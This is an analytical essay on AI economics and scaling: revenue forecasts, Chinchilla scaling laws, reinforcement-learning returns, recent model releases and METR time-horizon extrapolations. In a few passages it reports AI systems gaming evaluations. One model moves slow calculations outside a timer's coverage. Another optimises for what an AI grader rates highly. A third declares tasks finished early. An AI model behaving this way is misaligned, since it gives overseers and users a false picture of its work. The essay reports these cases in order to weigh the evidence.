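A stronger argument is that some work is hard to check. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would run to about 60,000 pages and that people can barely read it. Mathematicians can still trust it because the proof checker Lean has verified it. A company would have no such check for a legal strategy or reorganisation plan it could not follow, and might not learn for years whether the advice was good. Until then, it would have to pay someone able to judge the work.

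The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a very different conclusion from the same proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which he says the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He and Marcus agree that the methods work because of testing, but they disagree about how far the methods will reach. If AI can use testing to find better learning methods, it may overcome the weakness Sutskever describes and become good at work that nobody can check quickly. If it can't, AI companies will have to recover their money mainly from mathematics, code and other work with checkable results, and from helping people with the rest.

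## The case that AI pays its way without replacing most work

A third group expects AI companies to sell enough useful products to keep going, while machines take over most work slowly, if ever. This view has two main versions, which differ on what limits AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think organisations take decades to change, and that people can and should stay in charge. Ege Erdil thinks AI needs far more capability and computing power, but will eventually automate everything.

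### Slow adoption under human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, although both transformed the economy. They mean the label as a description of current AI, a forecast and a recommendation. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) describes four stages between a new capability and its economic effects. Models improve, companies build products around them, early adopters learn to use the products, and finally whole organisations change to make use of them. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

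His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power and changing nothing else, which did not work. The benefits took 40 years to arrive because owners had to rearrange factories around the assembly line and change how they trained and hired workers.

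Software engineering is an early test, because coding agents spread quickly there and few regulations restrict them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing the software and taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of the work. If so, making them instant would raise output by at most half, which is consistent with the 30% rise.

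A better agent might also speed up the deciding and the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a decision, making it well no longer gives a company an edge over its rivals, so people move on to harder decisions. They see no end to this because software keeps getting more complex. Their argument explains why harder decisions will keep appearing, but not why people will always be better than AI at making them.

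The argument about responsibility applies even if AI becomes better than people at the work. Laws, liability and professional norms can require a person to answer for work that AI could do alone. The engineer then resembles a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. But whether to require this is partly a political choice, so the forecast depends on legislators and courts as well as technology.

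For now, unreliable agents give employers another reason to keep people. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of its tasks, an employer can hand those over, but if it fails unpredictably three times in ten, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent benchmarks they examined distinguished between these two cases. It then tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

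Narayanan thinks today's models could transform the economy once organisations adapt. If he is right, AI revenue could keep growing for decades even if models stopped improving. But investors would then have less reason to pay for the next model, and makers of cheap open models would have plenty of time to catch up.

### Erdil's twenty-year forecast

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten. Erdil starts with the revenue the AI industry would earn once it had automated all of that work. As a rough measure, he uses the worldwide pay for jobs that people can do from home, which he estimates at $20 trillion a year. About $7.4 trillion of that is paid in the United States. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue had kept growing at its average rate, it would have reached $20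 trillion a year in seven or eight years.

Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and reached $800 billion in 2000, but was still below $10 trillion 25 years later. In the forecast he finds most plausible, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling took one year, the seventh would take 8.5 years, and all seven together would take 26 years.

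AI developers' revenue has not slowed like that so far. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled four times between the start of 2025 and August 2026. If the leading developers' $100 billion in revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach Erdil's $20 trillion in 2031. However, developers' revenue is a different measure from Nvidia's sales and started from a much smaller base. OpenAI's flat revenue in November and Anthropic's weaker third quarter may also be the start of the slowdown Erdil expects.

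His other main argument, about the cost of running AI, rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people do easily, such as seeing and moving, are very hard for computers. Erdil thinks this is because evolution has made human brains efficient at such things, so AI's advantage in speed and cost shrinks as it takes on more of what people do well. He says computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that agents do. Not all the gradualists accept the paradox. Narayanan calls it "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*.

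Erdil therefore assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10^21, equal to only four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, then in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations per second, roughly ten times the capacity of all human brains. The brain figure is very uncertain, and Erdil accepts that AI might need more or less computing power than a brain for the same work.

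AI could also shorten the wait by speeding up its own development. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. He thinks researchers also need chips for experiments and real-world data, and that automating research will be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general.

Erdil has a commercial interest in automation. He and two colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *Announcing Mechanize Inc*). It builds simulated workplaces in which AI developers train their models, and currently concentrates on software engineering. Faster automation would help the company, so his long forecast does little to promote it. But the forecast is more than a year and a half old. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates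 all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the dates of 15 forecasters, including Erdil, and reports that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

### How much revenue scaling needs

If replacement takes decades, AI companies have to fund themselves through ordinary sales in the meantime. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* estimated what that would take. The commenter is probably Vladimir Nesov, since he makes very similar predictions about hardware in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*.

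The commenter described a company with 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by about 2030, half for training and half for inference, at a cost of $100 billion a year. The essay's author replied that this assumed more computing power would make models qualitatively better, and gave the scenario perhaps a 20% chance. The commenter answered that they were claiming only that scaling would continue. That would require just one company with 2–4 gigawatts for training and the same amount for inference, which revenue of $40–80 billion a year should cover. Even if a bust cut training compute to a third, the largest models of 2031 would use roughly 70 to 130 times as much as the best models in use at the end of 2025.

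The commenter's figures work out to $10 billion a year per gigawatt, and Amodei estimated $10–15 billion. The table shows how much capacity each company could pay for at either end of Amodei's range if it spent all its 2026 revenue on computing. The commenter's scenario needs 4–8 gigawatts in total.

| Company | Annualised revenue | At $10 billion per gigawatt | At $15 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
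| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 8.1 gigawatts | 5.4 gigawatts |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $50 billion | 5.0 gigawatts | 3.3 gigawatts |

Salaries and other costs would reduce these amounts. Even so, the commenter thought $50 billion a year by 2030 was a very conservative estimate of what the leading company would earn, and Anthropic was already earning at a higher rate by July 2026.

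The commenter's argument is weakest in expecting spending to "scale down gracefully" if revenue fell short. Anthropic's spending commitments are now eleven times its annualised revenue. A company that has committed to far more capacity than its sales can support may fail, even if those sales would have paid for a smaller programme. The argument therefore works better for a company with other income, such as Google.

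Ordinary revenue would also pay for only a few more years of rapid scaling. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, scaling would slow, and repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

### High revenue alongside high employment

Only the gradualists predict that AI revenue will be very high while most people still have jobs. Those who expect fast replacement predict that revenue will reach trillions of dollars as AI takes over people's work. Those who expect a stall predict that revenue will fall far short of what the industry has spent.

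AI could pay its way by making workers more productive. A 10% rise in the productivity of remote work would add $2.2 trillion a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the value of that work. AI companies that captured half of that would earn $1.1 trillion, about eleven times what the leading developers earn now, without replacing anyone. But $1.1 trillion would not pay for the $3–4.5 trillion of computing that Amodei's projection implies for 2029, so the industry would have to build less than he expected.

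When AI makes workers more productive, whether they keep their jobs depends on how much demand for their product grows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to create so much demand that the number of software engineers may rise. They contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so much. Some occupations may be more like farming. If AI doubled what each worker produced and demand rose by only half, a quarter of the jobs would go, even though AI had remained a tool.

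High employment in 2026 is little evidence of which view is right. The leading developers' revenue of $100 billion is about 0.2% of the world's wages, and at that size most people would still be working under all three views. Employment will be a real test of them if revenue reaches a trillion dollars or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if the number of software engineers fell sharply while the amount of working software kept rising. They would also be wrong if companies stopped having people check agents in high-stakes work and failures did not increase. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found a divergence in employment linked to AI exposure that was still widening in mid-2026. This may be an early warning, though the lab could not say definitively whether AI was the cause. Narayanan says his framework holds until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves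 itself, an exception that makes the framework harder to refute. But he also predicts, more firmly, that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Erdil would see a jump in AI revenue per chip as a warning sign of widespread automation. In 2025 he estimated that AI brought in about $10,000 a year for the computing power of one H100, then a standard Nvidia data-centre chip. This was close to the world's economic output per person, and it had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had become far more capable. He expected no dramatic rise until AI had automated much of the economy.

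### Would a drop-in worker change this?

People who expect fast replacement reply that companies adopt tools slowly because they have to redesign their work around them. They argue that a system that could fully substitute for a remote employee would not require this redesign, because it could join the company's chats and take instructions from the same manager. Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024, and Patel later made a similar argument to Amodei. Aschenbrenner added that revenue might jump when such a system arrived, because many companies would have skipped the awkward earlier tools to wait for it.

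Narayanan answers that drop-in replacement failed when factories switched to electricity. But factory owners were fitting electric power into buildings designed for steam, whereas a drop-in AI worker would join an organisation designed for people. The employer might gain more by reorganising, but could save the wages without doing so. Narayanan's points about reliability and responsibility are harder to answer. An agent that fails unpredictably cannot fully replace a dependable employee, and the law may still require a person to approve its work.

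The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon such a worker will exist. Online freelance projects are a good place to look for one, because clients already buy finished work from strangers and would not have to reorganise anything to use AI. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs test AI on whole projects of this kind, including architecture, video and data analysis, in their Remote Labor Index. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that AI systems' success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. At the July rate, a client who gave all these projects to AI would still have needed a person for about five out of six.

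## Whether more computing power still produces more capable models

All three views depend on how much a model improves when its developer uses more computing power. Researchers have measured this most carefully for pretraining, using a number called the loss, which is high when a model gave little probability to the text that actually came next. The loss is an average over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a test set.

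### The scaling laws

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve. For a developer who divides computing power sensibly between a bigger model and more data, their law is

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so loss falls by 11%. This is the earlier accuracy formula turned upside down, so halving loss takes the same million-fold increase. The pattern held while computing power grew by a factor of about a hundred million. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve would have to flatten eventually, since loss cannot reach zero, but their formula has no term for this.

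Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. They trained over 400 models and described the results with a formula that separates the model's size from its data:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its data grow.

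Kaplan's group recommended using most of any extra computing power for larger models, while Hoffmann's recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher.

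The 2022 constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their fit was much better, and one of the original authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The last two rows below follow from the constants, assuming the developer always splits computing power in the best way.

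| | 2022 estimate | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Fall in reducible loss from ten times the computing power | 30% | 34% |
| Computing power needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

Chinchilla, for example, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. With the 2024 constants, the model-size term is 0.081 and the data term 0.075, so the reducible loss is about 0.157 and the total loss 1.974. Ten times the computing power would allow about three times the parameters and three times the data. The reducible loss would fall by a third, to 0.104, but the total would fall by less than 3%, to 1.921. On average, Chinchilla's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens, and the larger model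 would reduce that to 6.8.

Halving the whole loss takes a million times as much computing power under the 2020 law. No amount of computing power can halve it under the Chinchilla formula, because most of the loss is the fixed 1.82, but halving the part that can be removed takes only 49 times as much.

The formula still fits well. *Skaling*, a paper from August 2026, tested it on a large published set of training runs, where it accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss. The paper also combines features of the two older laws in a new formula, which accounted for 99.8% and usually predicted runs outside the fitted range better. But the largest of those public runs used only about 3 × 10^21 operations, while the largest models of 2026 probably used more than 10^27. Only the developers know exactly how well the curve has held between those two scales.

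### What a small fall in loss is worth

Loss is an average over all tokens, so it shows little about where a model has improved. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a model that already writes fluent English can improve little on them. The tokens that decide whether an answer is right, such as a minus sign in an equation, are rare and hardly affect the average. A 3% fall in loss could mean that a model now gets many of those tokens right, or only that it predicts punctuation slightly better.

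Some abilities have followed computing power quite closely. 80,000 Hours describes an OpenAI coding model that correctly answered steadily harder problems as its training compute increased 100,000-fold. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI found a predictable relationship between training compute and results on 23 coding problems. It is much harder to predict which new abilities will appear, or what customers will pay for them.

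In his essay on scaling published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people have been too impressed by how smooth these curves are. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the computing power of the model before. Ord points out that in most fields, anyone who used 70 times the resources would expect a visible improvement, and would take it as a bad sign if the next one needed 70 times more again. He thinks better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for every improvement, but that the next improvement still takes many times more than the last.

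Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the computing power. Better algorithms, which cut the computing power needed to a third each year, would alone provide the equivalent of that increase in about three and a half years. Effective compute, which grows twelvefold a year, would increase that much in 19 months.

Ord also gives the best answer to his own complaint, which is that revenue could grow quickly even if loss falls slowly. He suggests that a well-funded enough project might build AI able to replace more than half of human labour before its money ran out.

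At Anthropic, at least, revenue has so far grown much faster than spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in that spending at about fourfold a year. Part of the revenue growth came from customers discovering what existing models could do, so it overstates the return on better ones. But a company whose models were barely improving would have struggled to grow that fast for so long with cheaper rivals close behind.

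### How much text is left

Under Chinchilla's rule, a hundredfold increase in computing power requires ten times as much data. The 2020 experiments used 23 billion tokens and Chinchilla needed about 60 times as many, but the supply of good text is limited.

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have enough data, but that those of 2028 would ideally need 4.5 times as much as they will have, and those of 2031 would need 15 times as much. He expects the 2028 model to use about 2 × 10^28 operations. At the ideal ratio of 240 tokens for each parameter that is active at one time, it would need roughly 900 trillion tokens, which implies a stock of about 200 trillion.

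A developer can make up part of the shortfall by training on the same text more than once, and part by making the model larger than the ideal size. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly between the two. The 2028 model would be about twice the ideal size and be trained on all its text about twice, and the 2031 model would be four times the ideal size and be trained on its text four times. He thinks training on the same text four or five times is probably still useful.

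On these estimates, the data shortage slows progress but doesn't stop it. Nesov expects pretraining compute to grow 15-fold between 2026 and 2028. A design that uses a smaller share of the model's parameters for each token would double the benefit to 30-fold, though the data shortage might reduce that to 20-fold. He compares the likely improvement to the step from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, to Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. The step from 2028 to 2031 would be smaller, mainly because computing power will grow more slowly.

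No outsider knows how much data the leading companies have. One commenter on Nesov's post suggested that images, video and customers' code could make their collections much larger, but added that a million tokens of code reduces loss by perhaps half as much as a million tokens of ordinary language.

Developers can also train models on text written by models, such as the checked mathematics solutions described earlier. This works because checking shows which solutions are right, which the model that wrote them didn't know. If a model learned from thousands of unchecked business plans written by an earlier model, it would also learn the earlier model's mistakes. 80,000 Hours thinks checkable problems largely remove the data limit, which seems right for mathematics, programming and computer security.

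For other work, developers can ask a second model to grade the answers, since it is usually easier to recognise a good strategy than to devise one. Skills may also carry over from one kind of work to another. OpenAI's o1 became better at legal reasoning, although OpenAI did not seem to have trained it for that. But a model can learn to get high grades without doing the work well. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's newest large model as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

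Even automatic checks can be fooled. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to make a training program run faster, the model moved the slow calculations to a part of the program that the timer did not cover. People caught this because they inspected the attempts. Most office work is neither timed nor inspected in this way. A business plan is really tested only once, perhaps a year later, so a developer cannot collect 100,000 results of that kind.

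### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning buy

The best public figures on reinforcement learning come from charts that OpenAI released with its first reasoning models. Ord measured their slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). On a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, letting o1 reason 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope was similar for o1's successor, o3, whose score rose from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reasoning time therefore added about 30 percentage points, compared with about 16 for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

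Ord then made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Earlier research suggests that a model would need about 1,000 times more reasoning to match the gain from one generation. Based on Ord's slopes, it would need a million times more reinforcement learning.

Despite these poor returns, reinforcement learning at first improved models with little extra computing power, because developers were using so little of it. In the table, which follows Ord's arithmetic, one unit is the computing power used for pretraining.

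| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute | Total after ten times more reinforcement learning | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 9% to the cost of training, and the last multiplies that cost by nine. In October 2025 Ord thought the leading companies were close to the third row, and that one more tenfold increase would end the cheap gains. Now that reinforcement learning takes most of training compute, its compute can't grow much more than the total does. If its share is 60%, giving it the other 40% would increase its compute by only two thirds, and a developer could do that only once.

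Ord was right about the share, but models' mathematical ability improved much faster over the following year than his slopes suggested. One reason may be that developers became better at reinforcement learning. OpenAI had little reason to be economical with it while it was such a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites research in which one method improved more than twice as steeply as another, though at a much smaller scale. It also points out that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers.

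Longer reasoning gives better returns, but it can cost a lot on a single problem. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's models produced over 100 billion tokens while solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for its newest large model, so that many tokens would cost over $4 million. Few ordinary office tasks would justify that expense, though a famous theorem might.

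Epoch AI accepts that models trained with more reinforcement learning need long reasoning to perform at their best, but expects the cost to fall quickly. To answer about 27% of a set of FrontierMath problems, an OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million that December. The cost fell by only about two thirds, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. Epoch estimates very roughly that the price of a given ability drops five to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch warns that small, cheap models may look better on tests than they are in practice, so the true fall could be slower.

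A new ability may therefore arrive a year or two before it is cheap enough to compete with wages. The shortage of chips for longer reasoning is also easing only gradually. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would take about 18 months to add enough capacity to give each task ten times as much reasoning, if the number of tasks stayed the same.

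### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best recent evidence that larger models still bring larger gains. One way to measure its capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score that keeps rising after models have mastered any one test.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, partly from internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the release, estimates from Anthropic's chart that the index rose from about 153 to 161 in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, so eight points would normally have taken about six months. Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up range from 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on which model it counts as the start of the faster period. Because the choice of one model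 changes the estimate this much, a single model is weak evidence of a trend.

Judging by later models, the acceleration looks more like a single jump than a permanently faster pace. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back near the old trend line. In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5's AI research abilities were on the expected trend.

Anthropic attributes the jump to human research and has not published the details. Outsiders mostly credit a larger pretraining run, which 80,000 Hours calls the leading explanation. By a rough calculation, the jump is about the size that older trends would predict for a larger model. If scores rise 15.5 points a year while effective compute grows twelvefold, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 14 points, and an eight-point jump would take between three and four times as much compute. Nesov guesses that Mythos 5 used no more than four times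 the pretraining compute of Claude Opus 4. Both estimates are uncertain.

It was also uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on a similar index made from about fifteen computer-security tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

In late 2025, Ord wrote that the growth of pretraining had "stalled out". If the outsiders are right about Mythos Preview, developers had become unwilling to spend more on pretraining, but scaling it up still worked when one of them tried again.

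### Two disappointing releases

The pause Ord described began around GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was a very large model without the reasoning training that o1 had received. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it was widely seen as a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

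OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, breaking a pattern in which each main GPT model had used about 100 times as much as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to better returns from later stages of training and pressure to release quickly. OpenAI's spending on computing for research still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-4.5 was a poor use of chips when reinforcement learning needed very little computing power, but that is little evidence of whether its loss was higher than the scaling laws predicted. Reinforcement learning now uses as much computing power as pretraining or more, so a comparison of their returns would give a different result.

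GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, disappointed people in another way, although it was excellent by most tests. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch by 极客公园, gives Astra 62 points on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, second only to Claude Fable 5.2 with 65. Astra cost $4 per task, compared with $26.54 for Fable. *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批"史上最差"，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), by 新智元, reports that Astra was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that measures how efficiently a system learns new tasks. On the 25 public games, it needed 64% fewer moves than the human baseline. This is evidence that language models can cope with unfamiliar problems, at least when the problems are small and have clear rules.

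Even so, many people who tried Astra disliked it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called it unstable and odd, and said it was OpenAI's first leading model since GPT-4.5 without an obvious improvement. Testers said it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too early, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI thinks some of them missed last-minute changes, but Altman accepted that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to use. On one independent measure, Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, Astra only equalled its predecessor, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026).

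Astra is a weak test of scaling because OpenAI aimed for efficiency. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results from fewer output tokens, and the company cut the price by a fifth. The release is more useful as a warning that a model can gain several points on an index and still misunderstand what its user wants. An employer who hopes to replace someone needs a model that understands. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard it expects of employees.

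### Failed laws or unaffordable ones

"Scaling is over" can mean either that the scaling laws have failed or that following them has become too expensive. If the laws had failed, a much larger model trained on suitable data would have a loss well above the predicted curve. No published result shows this. Leading developers keep their largest runs secret, so a failure might not become public immediately, but a developer that had seen one would have little reason to keep buying chips for bigger runs.

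Even if the curve holds, the formula makes it likely that the next step will at some point cost more than it earns. Amodei expects a $10 billion model by 2028. Halving that model's reducible loss with the same methods and prices would cost about $490 billion, nearly five times what the leading AI developers now earn in a year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms will reduce that cost, though a developer that stopped expanding would have less computing power for finding those algorithms.

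If the scaling laws had failed, more money would not help after a funding crisis, and progress would have to wait for a new idea. If scaling up had only become too expensive, progress would continue more slowly as costs fell, and could speed up again once AI brought in more revenue.

As of December 2026, more computing power still produces more capable models, so the first of the three conditions holds. It will probably hold until at least 2028, because pretraining still appears to work and data will not be seriously short before then. But developers have used up the cheap early gains from reinforcement learning. Each large improvement will now need either a new method or a much larger budget, so the first condition depends increasingly on the third, that funding lasts.

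## Whether success on set tasks becomes the ability to do a job

Better models will replace workers only if the tasks the models can do add up to whole jobs. The best-known measure of progress towards that is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 the longest horizon of any public model was about 27 hours, more than three working days. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

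### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works in practice. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, whose results a program can score. It pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got a good score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

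success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

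In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

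METR needed new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but that the true value could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 12-hour and 27-hour estimates come from different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

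### Extrapolating to a month and a year of work

A person works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 hours in a year. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach T hours is

doubling time × log₂(T / 27)

Task length would have to double 2.6 more times to reach a month of work and 6.2 more times to reach a year. The table gives the results for the current doubling time and for the older one, counting from November 2026.

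| Task length at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 9 months, September 2027 | 18 months, June 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 43 months, July 2030 |

Errors in the measured horizons would not change these dates much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would move each date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

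Whether the pace will last is much less certain. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of spending on compute. Reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, but the slowdown had not appeared by November, with time horizons still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. One reason may be AI's contribution to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent speed-up at the company to AI.

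The extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that flat stretch, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the extrapolation assumes, but the data don't show whether this holds for tasks that take several months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A straight line on METR's chart may therefore not mean that usefulness is rising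 steadily.

Even if the trend holds, METR's tasks leave out much of what makes a year of work hard, which usually includes dealing with colleagues, changing goals and results that nobody can score automatically. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its human testers know nothing about the project beforehand, so it compares its tasks to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in the same time. Someone who already knows the project would be faster.

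### Reliability

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. As Todd's 20-step example showed, long tasks are hard to complete reliably because the chances of getting each step right multiply. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time still fails a 20-step task nearly one time in five, and it needs 99.9% accuracy on each step to finish 98% of the time.

The same reasoning gives a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into stricter ones. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, with hours measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/h). Ord suggested in 2025 that this constant failure rate fitted METR's data quite well. A 27-hour horizon implies a failure rate of about 2.5% an hour, and the following limits:

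| Success rate the employer needs | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

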